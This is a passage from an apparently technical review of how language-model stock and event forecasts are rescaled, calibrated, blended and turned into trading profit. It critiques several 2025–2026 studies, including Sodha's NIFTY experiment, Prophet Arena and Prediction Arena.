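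The two terms of a mixed loss can also push the scores toward different sizes. RankNet fits the difference between two scores to the odds that one stock beats the other. In LENS the scores are predicted daily returns, and a constant $\tau$ replaces RankNet's $\sigma$. If $\tau$ is 1 and a stock has a 55% chance of beating another, RankNet's ideal gap between their predicted returns is 20 percentage points. If the two returns are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 2%, the gap that minimizes squared error is only 0.36 points. Setting $\tau$ to about 56 would make the two terms agree in this case. With a much smaller $\tau$, the ranking term inflates the forecasts, so increasing $\phi$ to improve the order will make the predicted returns less accurate.

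## What standardising, winsorising and blending can repair

Changing the loss requires access to the model's weights, but someone using a commercial model through its public interface usually has only the numbers it outputs. Sodha standardised and rescaled each date's scores, then winsorised them at that date's 5th and 95th percentiles. For the reasoning model, Sodha also tested blending the scores with another model's.

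Algebra shows most of what these steps can do, before any data come in. The table assumes Sodha's equal-weight trading rule.

| Repair | Order within a date | Scale | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Same | Every date gets the same average and spread | Same |
| Rescaling | Same | All standardised scores grow or shrink together | Same |
| Winsorising | Same, except for ties at the ends | Extremes move inwards | Same, unless the rule has to choose among tied stocks |
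| Blending | Can change | Usually narrower | Can rise or fall |

### Standardising

On any one date, standardising subtracts the same average from every score and divides by the same positive number, so the stocks keep their ranks. Rank IC therefore stays the same, and a fund that trades on ranks holds the same stocks and pays the same costs. Rescaling also preserves the ranks, so neither step could have improved rank IC, the main measure in Sodha's study.

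These adjustments preserve the order only among forecasts that are adjusted in the same way. In the BETA experiments, Guo and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the sizes of the forecasts and the sizes of the actual moves. It was 0.06 for the untrained 8B model, and still 0.06 after they multiplied every forecast by the best constant. Using a separate constant for each forecasting horizon raised it to 0.11, because this could change the order of forecasts across horizons. Training the model raised it to 0.31.

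Standardising can change the sign of a forecast, which is sometimes useful. Guo and colleagues found that existing models predicted gains on 69% to 76% of the tasks, although only 51% of the returns were positive. Subtracting each date's average forecast removes whatever part of this upward bias all the stocks share, which multiplying by a positive constant cannot do.

Unfortunately, the average may also contain information. Suppose a model forecasts three stocks on three days, and the training returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%.

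| Day | Raw forecasts | Standardised and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1%, +2%, +3% | −2%, 0%, +2% |
| Tuesday | −3%, −2%, −1% | −2%, 0%, +2% |
| Wednesday | +0.01%, +0.02%, +0.03% | −2%, 0%, +2% |

The model forecast that the market would rise on Monday and fall on Tuesday, but the adjusted forecasts for the two days are the same. This may not matter to a fund that balances its purchases with short positions, but it would matter to an investor deciding how much to hold in shares. On Wednesday the model's original forecasts were almost the same for every stock, perhaps because there was no news, yet the adjusted forecasts differ from stock to stock as much as on the other days. A fund that sizes its positions by the adjusted forecasts will therefore take full-sized positions on Wednesday too.

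A gentler repair subtracts each date's average forecast and then multiplies all dates by the same constant, which preserves the differences in spread between dates. This makes sense only if the spread of the forecasts is informative, which a user can check by comparing rank IC on dates with wide and narrow spreads.

Dividing by a small spread also magnifies rounding. If a model prints three decimals and gives four stocks 0.001 and a fifth 0.002, the adjusted forecasts are −0.9% for the four and +3.6% for the fifth, so a difference of one unit in the last printed digit becomes a gap of 4.5 percentage points.

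Coarse scores like these are common. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models score companies on their quarterly reports. The models could choose any number from −1 to 1, but used an average of only about 5.3 different values per date. *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had four OpenAI models score the members of Chinese share indices each month. GPT-5.6 Luna gave every stock in the CSI 500 the same score in 4 of 72 months, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 7.

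More often, several stocks tied at the cutoff for the fund's purchases, and an arbitrary rule chose among them. This happened in 62 months for Luna and 60 for Terra. When Wu and colleagues tried 50 different tie rules on the same scores, Luna's annual return after costs ranged from 10.1% to 12.3% and Terra's from 5.3% to 7.5%.

No adjustment of the printed scores can separate tied stocks, but averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, can, as it does for grades. In *FinATOM*, Ouyang and Lee (2026) rank stocks this way, using a small Llama model they trained to express a return as one of 41 tokens.

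### Rescaling to the spread of returns

For forecasts with the right average, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the returns, whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the earlier formula for mean squared error simplifies to

$$\text{MSE} = s^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho s\sigma$$

If the predictions have the same spread as the returns, as Calibrank's nearly do, then $s = \sigma$ and the error is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, or $1.96\sigma^2$ at a correlation of 0.02. The error is smallest when $s = \rho\sigma$, where it is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. The table gives the error as a multiple of $\sigma^2$.

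| Spread of the forecasts | $\rho = 0.02$ | $\rho = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (constant forecast) | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| $\rho\sigma$ | 0.9996 | 0.99 |
| $0.1\sigma$ | 1.006 | 0.99 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| $\sigma$ | 1.96 | 1.80 |

Forecasts beat a constant forecast only if their spread is below $2\rho\sigma$, so at full spread the correlation has to exceed 0.5. Correlations in stock forecasting are far lower. *RICE-Alpha* (2026), which corrects the forecasts of language-model agents, reports a rank IC of about 0.036 in the United States and 0.040 in Hong Kong, the best results in its comparison. At a correlation of 0.04, the mean squared error at full spread is $1.92\sigma^2$.

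Sodha's prompt has the same problem. Sodha asks the model for the expected return, but also tells it that one-day values typically have a standard deviation of 0.8% to 1.5% across stocks and that it should use realistic dispersion. That range is reasonable for actual returns, but expected returns at a correlation of 0.02 would have a spread of only 0.02% to 0.03%, which would presumably count as a collapse to zero under the prompt's instructions.

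The remedy is to regress past returns on past scores and use the fitted line to forecast. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes Mincer and Zarnowitz's division of squared error into a part due to the wrong average, a part due to the wrong slope and a residual. If forecasts have the same variance as returns, $\sigma^2$, and a correlation of 0.02 with them, the slope part is $(1-\rho)^2\sigma^2 = 0.9604\sigma^2$ and the residual is $0.9996\sigma^2$. Fitting the slope removes the slope part, but no linear adjustment reduces the residual.

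A rough estimate of the slope is enough. With 10,000 independent past forecasts, its standard error on standardised scores is about $0.01\sigma$, which adds roughly $0.0001\sigma^2$ to the error. That is a quarter of the tiny gain from having a signal at all, but trivial next to the $0.96\sigma^2$ of error that the regression removes. A negative estimated slope would reverse the model's ranking. With a signal this weak, the negative sign could easily be due to chance, so the constant forecast is safer in that case.

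### Winsorising

Winsorising lowers every score above an upper limit to that limit and raises every score below a lower limit to that limit. This can create ties but cannot otherwise change the order of the scores.

Whether it creates any depends on the number of stocks. Most software finds a percentile by linear interpolation. For $n$ scores numbered in ascending order from 0 to $n-1$, the 95th percentile is at position $0.95(n-1)$.

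| Stocks | Position of the 95th percentile | Effect at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | Top score moves a fifth of the way towards the second |
| 11 | 9.5 | Top score moves halfway towards the second |
| 21 | 19 | Top score falls to the second, so the two tie |
| 36 | 33.25 | Top two scores fall to the same limit and tie |

The bottom of the list behaves in the same way. Sodha's study used universes of 5, 11, 21 and 36 stocks, so if the software interpolates linearly, winsorising left the order unchanged for the two smaller universes and tied the top two and the bottom two stocks in the larger ones. This has little effect on rank correlation. Tying two neighbours moves each by half a place, and the ties can change one day's correlation by at most about 0.025 with 21 stocks and 0.009 with 36. The correlation can rise or fall, since the model may have had a tied pair in the wrong order.

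For a fund that buys equal amounts of the top few stocks, a tie between two of those stocks makes no difference. Winsorising matters more to a fund that bets in proportion to the forecasts, because it limits the largest bets. In a small universe, it limits them only a little. In the rounding example above, with five stocks, it lowers the +3.6% forecast only to +2.7%.

Winsorising also narrows the forecasts, cutting their standard deviation by about 9% in a large, bell-shaped cross-section. This would lower the squared error of full-spread forecasts from $1.96\sigma^2$ to about $1.80\sigma^2$, but a constant forecast would still do much better.

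### Blending

Blending can improve the order because it brings in information from another model. Suppose two sets of standardised scores have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with returns and $r$ with each other. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the blend has a correlation of

$$\rho_{\text{blend}} = \frac{w_1\rho_1 + w_2\rho_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2r}}$$

The numerator is the blend's covariance with standardised returns, and the denominator is the blend's standard deviation. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximates rank correlation well when the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

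Take signals of 0.04 and 0.01 with a correlation of 0.2 between them. Equal weights give $0.05/\sqrt{2.4} = 0.032$, which is worse than using the better model alone. The best weights are proportional to $\rho_1 - r\rho_2$ and $\rho_2 - r\rho_1$, or 0.038 and 0.002. The better model gets 95% of the weight, and the blend reaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho_1^2 + \rho_2^2 - 2r\rho_1\rho_2}{1-r^2}} = 0.04005$$

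The blend with the best possible weights therefore improves on the better model by 0.00005. An equal-weight blend would help only if the weaker signal's correlation were above 0.022. Choosing the weights well requires knowing both correlations to within a few thousandths, which for returns takes tens of thousands of independent forecasts.

Blending works much better when two models are about equally good and make different mistakes. If two signals each have a correlation of 0.04 with the outcome and 0.2 with each other, their blend has a correlation of 0.052 with the outcome. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, the blend reaches only 0.0405.

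Users can also blend repeated answers from one model. Wu and colleagues ran each model five times on the same data for the SSE 50, an index of 50 large companies listed in Shanghai. The average rank correlation between two runs was 0.89 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.99 for GPT-6 Astra. By the same formula, averaging five runs would multiply Luna's correlation with returns by about 1.05 and leave Astra's almost unchanged.

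A blend can also lower squared error while making the ranking worse. Averaging two standardised signals with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the spread to 77% of the original. In the example with signals of 0.04 and 0.01, squared error falls from $1.92\sigma^2$ for the better model at full spread to $1.55\sigma^2$ for the equal-weight blend, but the correlation with the outcome also falls, from 0.04 to 0.032. Nearly all of the reduction in error comes from the narrower spread, and multiplying the better model's scores by 0.77 would have reduced the error slightly more.

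The effect of blending on turnover depends on how the two sets of scores change from day to day. Averaging tends to make a ranking more stable when each model has its own daily noise. But blending a steady model with an erratic one produces a portfolio that changes more often than the steady model's would alone.

### Maps for probabilities

When the forecast is the probability of an event, such as a share rising, the usual repairs are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic calibration. Each one fits a map from stated to corrected probabilities on past cases with known outcomes. The first two work on the log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

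$$\text{temperature:}\ \operatorname{logit}(q) = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\tau} \qquad\qquad \text{Platt:}\ \operatorname{logit}(q) = a\operatorname{logit}(p) + b$$

A temperature of 2 turns 80% into 67% and leaves 50% unchanged, so it can correct overconfidence but not a general tendency to predict gains. Platt scaling can correct both, because it also adds a constant $b$ to all the log-odds.

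Isotonic calibration can fit any map that never decreases. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, on which *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) bases its measure of miscalibration. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and averages the outcomes of neighbouring cases wherever a higher forecast has a lower observed frequency. If the outcomes in order of forecast are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the corrected probabilities are 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. So few cases can't justify probabilities of 0 or 1, so isotonic calibration needs far more data than the other two methods.

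All three keep the order of the forecasts, provided that $a$ is positive, although isotonic calibration adds ties.

Applying a temperature to a distribution over many values, by contrast, can reorder the means. The keyboard review discussed earlier had a mean of 3.2 stars at a temperature of 1 and about 3.8 at ¼. A review with its probability split evenly between three and four stars has a mean of 3.5 at every temperature, so it ranks above the keyboard review at 1 and below it at ¼.

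### Sodha's experiment

Sodha compared language models with conventional ones on stocks from the NIFTY, an index of large Indian companies. The conventional models were ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained on 48 months of data and forecast the next month, and then the window moved forward. In each window, Sodha kept the 5, 11, 21 or 36 most heavily traded stocks.

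The language models received similar inputs but no training on the returns. The prompt contained standardised indicators for every stock, such as recent momentum, volatility, changes in trading volume and the distance from a recent high, and a request for the next day's expected return. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answered directly, while OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5 could first use up to 512 tokens of hidden reasoning.

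According to Sodha, gpt-5 ranked stocks less well as the number of stocks grew, while the performance of gpt-4o-mini and the conventional models stayed roughly level. The paper graphs these results but doesn't give the rank IC values. It does give net Sharpe ratios and the results of Diebold–Mariano tests, which compare the average squared error of two forecasters. In the table, "adjusted" means standardised, rescaled and winsorised.

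| Model | Test against ridge: 5 stocks | 11 | 21 | 36 | Net Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | – | – | – | – | 4.156 |
| gpt-4o-mini, raw | 7.0 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 8.0 | not reported |
| gpt-4o-mini, adjusted | 5.1 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 1.471 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.476 |
| gpt-5, raw | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 4.6 | not reported |
| gpt-5, adjusted and blended | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 | −0.426 |
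| gpt-5, adjusted | 6.3 | 8.7 | 13.2 | 17.5 | −5.667 |

Sodha concludes that reasoning models are not ready for short-term stock ranking, even with adjusted outputs. The portfolio results support this, but the paper is a single-author preprint and several parts of it are hard to accept.

The ridge result is the most suspicious, because a net Sharpe ratio above 4 from daily trading in India's most liquid shares would be extraordinary. The daily CatBoost portfolio described earlier had a higher ratio, but that was before costs, and the portfolio relied heavily on small companies. Luck is unlikely to explain the ridge result. If the data begin in 2019, as the paper indicates, the test period is at least two and a half years, and the standard error of the ratio is about 0.6.

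An error in the backtest seems more likely. Sodha standardised most features for each stock over time. If the averages used the whole sample, later data leaked into earlier features, although Sodha reports using only information available on the day. The simulated fund may also have traded at the same closing prices used to compute the features. And Sodha averaged Sharpe ratios across test windows, which can give a higher figure than a single ratio for the whole period because calm months count for more.

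The comparison between gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5 does not isolate reasoning either, since they are different models. A budget of 512 tokens allows about 100 tokens per stock with 5 stocks but only 14 with 36, and the larger universes could include more indicators for each stock. Rankings may be worse in larger universes because the model has fewer tokens per stock, rather than because of a limit of reasoning itself. Sodha partly acknowledges this and suggests that the budget should grow with the number of stocks.

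There is even less evidence on the repairs. By the algebra above, standardising and rescaling could not have changed an equal-weight portfolio, and winsorising could have changed it only by creating ties. Blending did change it, raising gpt-5's Sharpe ratio from −5.667 to −0.426. The paper doesn't name the other model in the blend or give the weights. If the other model was ridge, the random forest or gpt-4o-mini, it would have had a higher Sharpe ratio alone than the blend did.

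### Did the language models have lower squared error?

Sodha writes that the language models achieved small but statistically significant reductions in squared error relative to ridge, but elsewhere that ridge was seldom beaten. These statements cannot both be right, because all 20 test results for the language models are positive and significant at the 1% level. Ridge lost every comparison if a positive value means that the language model had the lower error, and lost none if it means that the language model had the higher error.

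The paper does not state the sign convention or the squared errors, but the algebra strongly suggests that positive values mean a higher error. Ridge regression shrinks its forecasts towards the average, so its squared error should be close to $\sigma^2$. The adjusted language-model forecasts vary nearly as much as returns do, so their squared error should be 1.8 to 2 times as large unless their correlation with returns was very high.

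The table fits this reading. Adjusting the forecasts raised the test value in seven of eight cases, as expected if stretching them increased the error. Blending then lowered the test value in all four universes, as expected if narrowing the spread reduced the error. The opposite reading would require that stretching weak forecasts improved their accuracy relative to ridge, and that averaging them with another model undid some of that improvement.

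The rescaling step probably increased the squared error it was meant to reduce. This weakens the paper's evidence that likelihood training causes poor squared error, because much of the error came from a step applied after the model made its forecasts. Shrinking the forecasts with a fitted slope would not have lowered rank IC.

### Similar tests with newer models

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested reasoning more cleanly by changing only each model's reasoning setting. They used DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rank 100 US stocks on 241 days in 2024. The models received numerical indicators, news, or news with the company names and dates removed. A simulated fund bought the top ten stocks, shorted the bottom ten and held each position for five days.

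Raising the reasoning setting from the lowest level to "low" changed net returns by −1.1 to +6.2 basis points a day across the nine combinations of model and input, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Thirteen of the 18 portfolios lost money after costs. When Chen and Wang repeated the requests three times on 48 of the dates, the "low" setting reduced DeepSeek's return on the masked news by 9.0 basis points a day, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 16.2.

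This matches Sodha's finding that reasoning gave no clear advantage after costs. But the main tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 6 basis points a day, or more than 15% a year, so they could easily have missed a worthwhile gain. Chen and Wang also did not include ridge or any other conventional model.

Blending scores from repeated requests can have unpredictable effects near the cutoff for a portfolio. For Gemini with numerical inputs, the benefit of reasoning averaged +1.9 basis points a day over three runs. When the scores from those runs were averaged before picking stocks, the benefit was −0.2 basis points a day. Both figures are well within the noise. Still, a small change in an average score can replace one stock in the top ten with another, so the blended portfolio may not perform like the average of the separate ones.

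Wu and colleagues did include ridge regression. Their models scored stocks on nine characteristics, such as dividend yield, momentum and volatility, and the fund bought the top-scoring fifth each month for 72 months. The table gives Sharpe ratios after costs of 10 basis points per trade. The "equal average" is a simple mean of the nine characteristics.

| Method | SSE 50 | CSI 300 | CSI 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
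| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Ridge | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Equal average | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

These ratios are ordinary in size, and the large gap between ridge and the language models is gone, although monthly portfolios without short positions are not directly comparable with Sodha's daily ones. With six years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.4. None of the language models' returns differed significantly from those of the equal average.

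One reason may be that the models ranked stocks in much the same way as the equal average. On the SSE 50, the equal average's rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.95 with the models' rankings, and a fixed linear formula fitted to each model's earlier rankings reached 0.92 to 0.98. Blending one of these models with the equal average would therefore add little, as in the example of two equally good signals with a correlation of 0.95.

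In two other studies, a language model outperformed ridge. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B management's discussion of results from companies' quarterly filings, along with financial data and analysts' forecasts. Without training on returns, the model had a rank IC of 0.101 between 2013 and 2024. Ridge models trained on past returns scored 0.071 with the financial data and forecasts alone, and 0.074 with the text as well. On the dates the models had in common, the language model's lead was about three standard errors.

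That target is easier to predict than tomorrow's price. For a filing published while the market was open, Wang and colleagues counted the whole day's return, including any movement before publication. Over the full sample from 2001, the rank IC of Qwen3-32B with the same inputs fell from 0.074 on the day of the filing to 0.034 on the next day. The paper compares the model with ridge only on the day of the filing. Look-ahead contamination may also have helped, although removing names and dates from a version without the analysts' forecasts lowered its rank IC only from 0.076 to 0.072.

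*Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) had a language model rank investment factors using the economic estimates available at the time. The model's average monthly rank IC was 0.131, compared with less than 0.06 for ridge regression, but a permutation test gave a *p*-value of 0.11, so this result could be due to chance.

The inputs may explain why language models did better here than in Sodha's test. Sodha supplied a table of technical indicators, which a linear regression can use directly, weighting each one by how well it predicted past returns. A quarterly filing contains thousands of words of explanation, and a model pretrained on text has an advantage in reading them.

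## From a forecast to profit after costs

A forecast that beats ridge regression can still lose money after trading costs. Whether it makes a profit depends on how the expected gain compares with those costs, how much the investor bets, and how long the forecast stays useful.

### When a trade is worth making

Suppose a trader who owns nothing expects a share to return $m$ over the next day and plans to sell it afterwards. Each trade costs $c$, so buying and selling earns $m - 2c$ on average, and doing nothing earns zero. The trader should therefore buy only if

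$$m > 2c$$

Short selling is worthwhile if the expected fall is greater than $2c$ plus the borrowing fee. If the forecast lies between this limit and the one for buying, a trader who doesn't own the share should leave it alone. Someone who already owns it has to pay to sell it whether they sell today or tomorrow, so they should keep it as long as $m$ is above zero, even if $m$ is too small to justify buying.

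The rule only works if the trader first shrinks the forecasts to the right scale. If they have a correlation of 0.02 with returns and daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, correctly scaled forecasts have a standard deviation of only 3 basis points. At 5 basis points per trade, a round trip costs 10 basis points. If the forecasts are normally distributed, fewer than one in a thousand is large enough to act on. If the trader instead stretches the same forecasts to the full spread of returns, as Sodha did, about 95% of them appear large enough.

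The rule has a more general form for events. Let $p$ be the probability of the event, $F$ the cost of a false alarm (acting when the event does not happen) and $M$ the cost of a miss (failing to act when it does). Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and not acting has an expected cost of $pM$, so it is better to act when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a school thinks that missing a wrongly graded essay is nine times as bad as checking a correctly graded one, it should check every essay with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For a share that will either rise or fall by 1%, with a round-trip cost of 0.2%, buying before a fall loses 1.2% and not buying before a rise forgoes 0.8%, so a trader should buy only if the chance of a rise is above 60%. Acting on the more likely outcome, as a user of greedy decoding would, is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

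### The same rank IC with different turnover

Consider a fund that buys the top tenth of stocks and shorts the bottom tenth, in equal amounts. Its forecasts have a rank IC of 0.02, and daily returns again have a standard deviation of 1.5%. If the scores are bell-shaped, those in the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and those in the bottom tenth average the same distance below it. Treating rank IC as an ordinary correlation, the expected gain before costs is

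$$2 \times 1.755 \times 0.02 \times 1.5\% \approx 0.105\%$$

or 10.5 basis points a day. To replace all its holdings, the fund has to sell its old shares, buy new ones, close its old short positions and open new ones. At 5 basis points each, these four trades cost 20 basis points. The table gives the results in basis points a day, leaving out borrowing fees.

| Holdings replaced each day | Gain before costs | Trading cost | Net profit |
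|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5 | 20 | −9.5 |
| 52.5% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 6 | +4.5 |

Rank IC is 0.02 in every row. The share of its holdings that the fund replaces each day depends on how much the scores change from day to day. If each day's scores are unrelated to the previous day's, the fund replaces 90% of its holdings, since a tenth of the stocks stay in their group by chance. A correlation of 0.9 between consecutive days' scores reduces this to about 31%. At 0.7, the fund replaces just over half and makes no profit after costs.

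A fund with unstable scores can limit its turnover by keeping each position for five days and replacing a fifth of the portfolio each day. This caps the cost at 4 basis points a day, but the positions have to keep earning after the first day. If the forecast's correlation with returns falls by a tenth each day, the average gain over the five days is 8.6 basis points a day, leaving a net profit of 4.6. If the correlation halves each day, the average gain is 4.1, leaving a net profit of about 0.1.

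### Similar rankings, different portfolios

In the FinRankGRPO experiments, Deng and colleagues also turned their models' weekly rankings of 15 exchange-traded funds into portfolios. They used entropy pooling, which starts from a set of possible returns and adjusts their probabilities as little as possible until the funds' expected returns follow the predicted order. An optimiser then chose the long-only portfolio with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. Trading costs were 5 basis points per unit of turnover.

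| Training reward | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG of the top three | 0.014 | 0.344 |
| Exact match | 0.013 | 0.436 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.012 | 0.522 |
| Spearman-based | 0.018 | 0.689 |

The model trained with Kendall's tau had a slightly lower rank correlation than the one trained with NDCG, but a much higher Sharpe ratio. Among other methods that all had a rank correlation of 0.015, Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.273 for LambdaMART to 0.574 for FinRankGRPO applied to the base version of Qwen3-4B. Splitting the money equally among the 15 funds, with no forecast, gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.502.

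In the separate test on June to December 2025, GPT-4o-mini's rankings had a correlation of −0.021 with the actual order, yet the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.953. This is probably because a portfolio without short positions can do well in a rising market even if its ranking is poor.

These results don't establish which reward would earn the most in the future. Deng and colleagues report that the Spearman-based reward gave a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than exact match (*p* = 0.005), but this test, like their interval for rank correlation, accounts only for variation among runs. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio estimated from six years of returns is about 0.4, larger than any difference in the table.

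The optimiser also had a large effect. When Deng and colleagues gave it random rankings, the portfolio returned 5.2% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.070, while holding equal amounts of each fund returned 11.9%. Reversing the trained model's rankings produced a slightly higher Sharpe ratio of 0.119, even though the reversed rankings were negatively correlated with the actual order. The optimiser had no penalty for turnover and no limit on the amount in any one fund. Selling and rebuying a whole portfolio every week at 5 basis points per trade costs 5.2% a year, so trading costs could explain much of the shortfall with random rankings.

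### Forecasting against a market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a "Yes" contract costs $q$ dollars, a false alarm (buying when the event doesn't happen) loses $q$, and a miss (not buying when it does) forgoes a profit of $1-q$. The probability threshold for buying is therefore $q$. Ignoring fees, a trader should buy Yes if their probability $p$ is above $q$, and the opposite "No" contract if it is below.

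Forecasters in these markets usually report a Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A model that copies the price has the same Brier score as the market. But its probability never differs from the price, so a trader using it has no reason to buy anything and earns nothing.

To see how accuracy and profit are related, suppose the trader buys $p-q$ contracts, with a negative number meaning No contracts. If $o$ is the outcome, and $B_p$ and $B_q$ are the Brier scores of the forecast and the price, the average profit before fees is

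$$\mathbb{E}[(p-q)(o-q)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(B_q - B_p + \mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]\right)$$

Profit depends on how much the forecast improves on the market's Brier score and on how far it differs from the price. Both are zero if the forecast copies the price. A forecast can have a worse Brier score than the price and still make money if it differs from the price by enough and in the right direction.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the forecast with the better Brier score loses money. An event has a 60% chance of happening, and a Yes contract costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The 45% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33 (lower is better). But a trader who follows it buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while a trader who follows the 90% forecast buys Yes and gains 10 cents.

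That result assumes that both traders bet the same amount however confident they are. Yang and colleagues also work out how to split a fixed budget between Yes and No for traders with different attitudes to risk. A trader who cares only about the average return puts everything on one side. A trader who wants to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth puts a share $p$ on Yes and $1-p$ on No, whatever the price. The logarithm of this trader's wealth then changes by

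$$\ln\frac{p}{q}\ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \text{ if it does not}$$

This is exactly the difference in log loss between the market and the forecaster. So for one kind of trader, likelihood and profit are the same objective, as long as trading is free. If the two forecasters in the example bet this way, their order reverses. Their average change in log wealth is equivalent to losing about 25% of the stake per bet for the 90% forecaster and about 2.5% for the 45% forecaster.

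### Results from Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues built the Prophet Arena benchmark from 1,367 events on Kalshi, a US prediction market. About three-quarters were sports events. Every model received the same news articles and current prices, then gave a probability for each outcome. A simulated trader bet one dollar on whichever side looked better at the market price, given the model's probabilities.

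The table shows some of the 23 model variants and a baseline that copies the market. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A return of 1 means breaking even. Ranks out of 24 are in brackets.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 (6) |
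| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 (5) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 (14) |

Across all 24 forecasters, the ranks for Brier score have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the ranks for calibration, but only 0.17 with the ranks for return. Noise in the returns explains part of the lower correlation. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1's return runs from 0.889 to 1.075, which includes the returns of all the top 13 forecasters.

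Every forecaster lost money on average. The simulated trader had to bet on every market, even when the forecast matched the price, so the price-copying baseline lost about 10 cents per dollar. Under the act-or-not rule, the baseline would have placed no bets, lost nothing and beaten all 23 models. It may have lost money because traders overpaid for unlikely outcomes. If a 3-cent contract pays out only 2% of the time, each dollar spent on such contracts returns 67 cents on average.

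The models' good Brier scores may come largely from the prices in their prompts. In a smaller test on 100 events, removing the news and leaving only the market data made the average score only slightly worse. Yang and colleagues also found that, for outcomes that did happen, most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market. This difference hardly affects the Brier score but can lose a trader money. If the price of 97 cents is right and a model gives 92%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0025, but the simulated trader would buy No for 3 cents because the model's probability implies that it is worth 8.

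The models did better than the market when the outcome was far off, but the market was more accurate close to the outcome, when prices reacted to news faster than the models did. A trader might therefore do better by using the models only for early forecasts.

Beating a benchmark simpler than the market price is weak evidence of profit. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without news or prices. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the overall frequency of Yes. But the market price already reflects much more information than that frequency, so these scores don't show whether anyone could have made money from the forecasts.

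### Trading with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and place trades every 15 to 45 minutes. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket with real money. The win rate in the table is the share of settled Polymarket positions that made a profit.

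| Model | Kalshi return | Polymarket return | Polymarket win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.81% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0.00% | no trades |

Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades, had the best Polymarket result. Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate, 71.4%, but the second-largest loss, while GLM-4.7 almost broke even with a win rate of 10.5%. A win rate doesn't account for the price paid. For example, buying contracts at 80 cents and winning 71.4% of the time would lose about 11% of the money, while buying at 10 cents and winning 10.5% of the time would gain 5%. Grok 4.20's win rate is also very uncertain, because the model made only 18 trades and may have won just five of seven settled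 positions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a stricter test than accuracy because a trader has to be right when the market is wrong. They contrast buying a contract at 99 cents, which shows little insight, with buying one at 20 cents and winning. Their argument is reasonable over many trades, but a single win at 20 cents is weak evidence, since a contract correctly priced at 20 cents should win one time in five.

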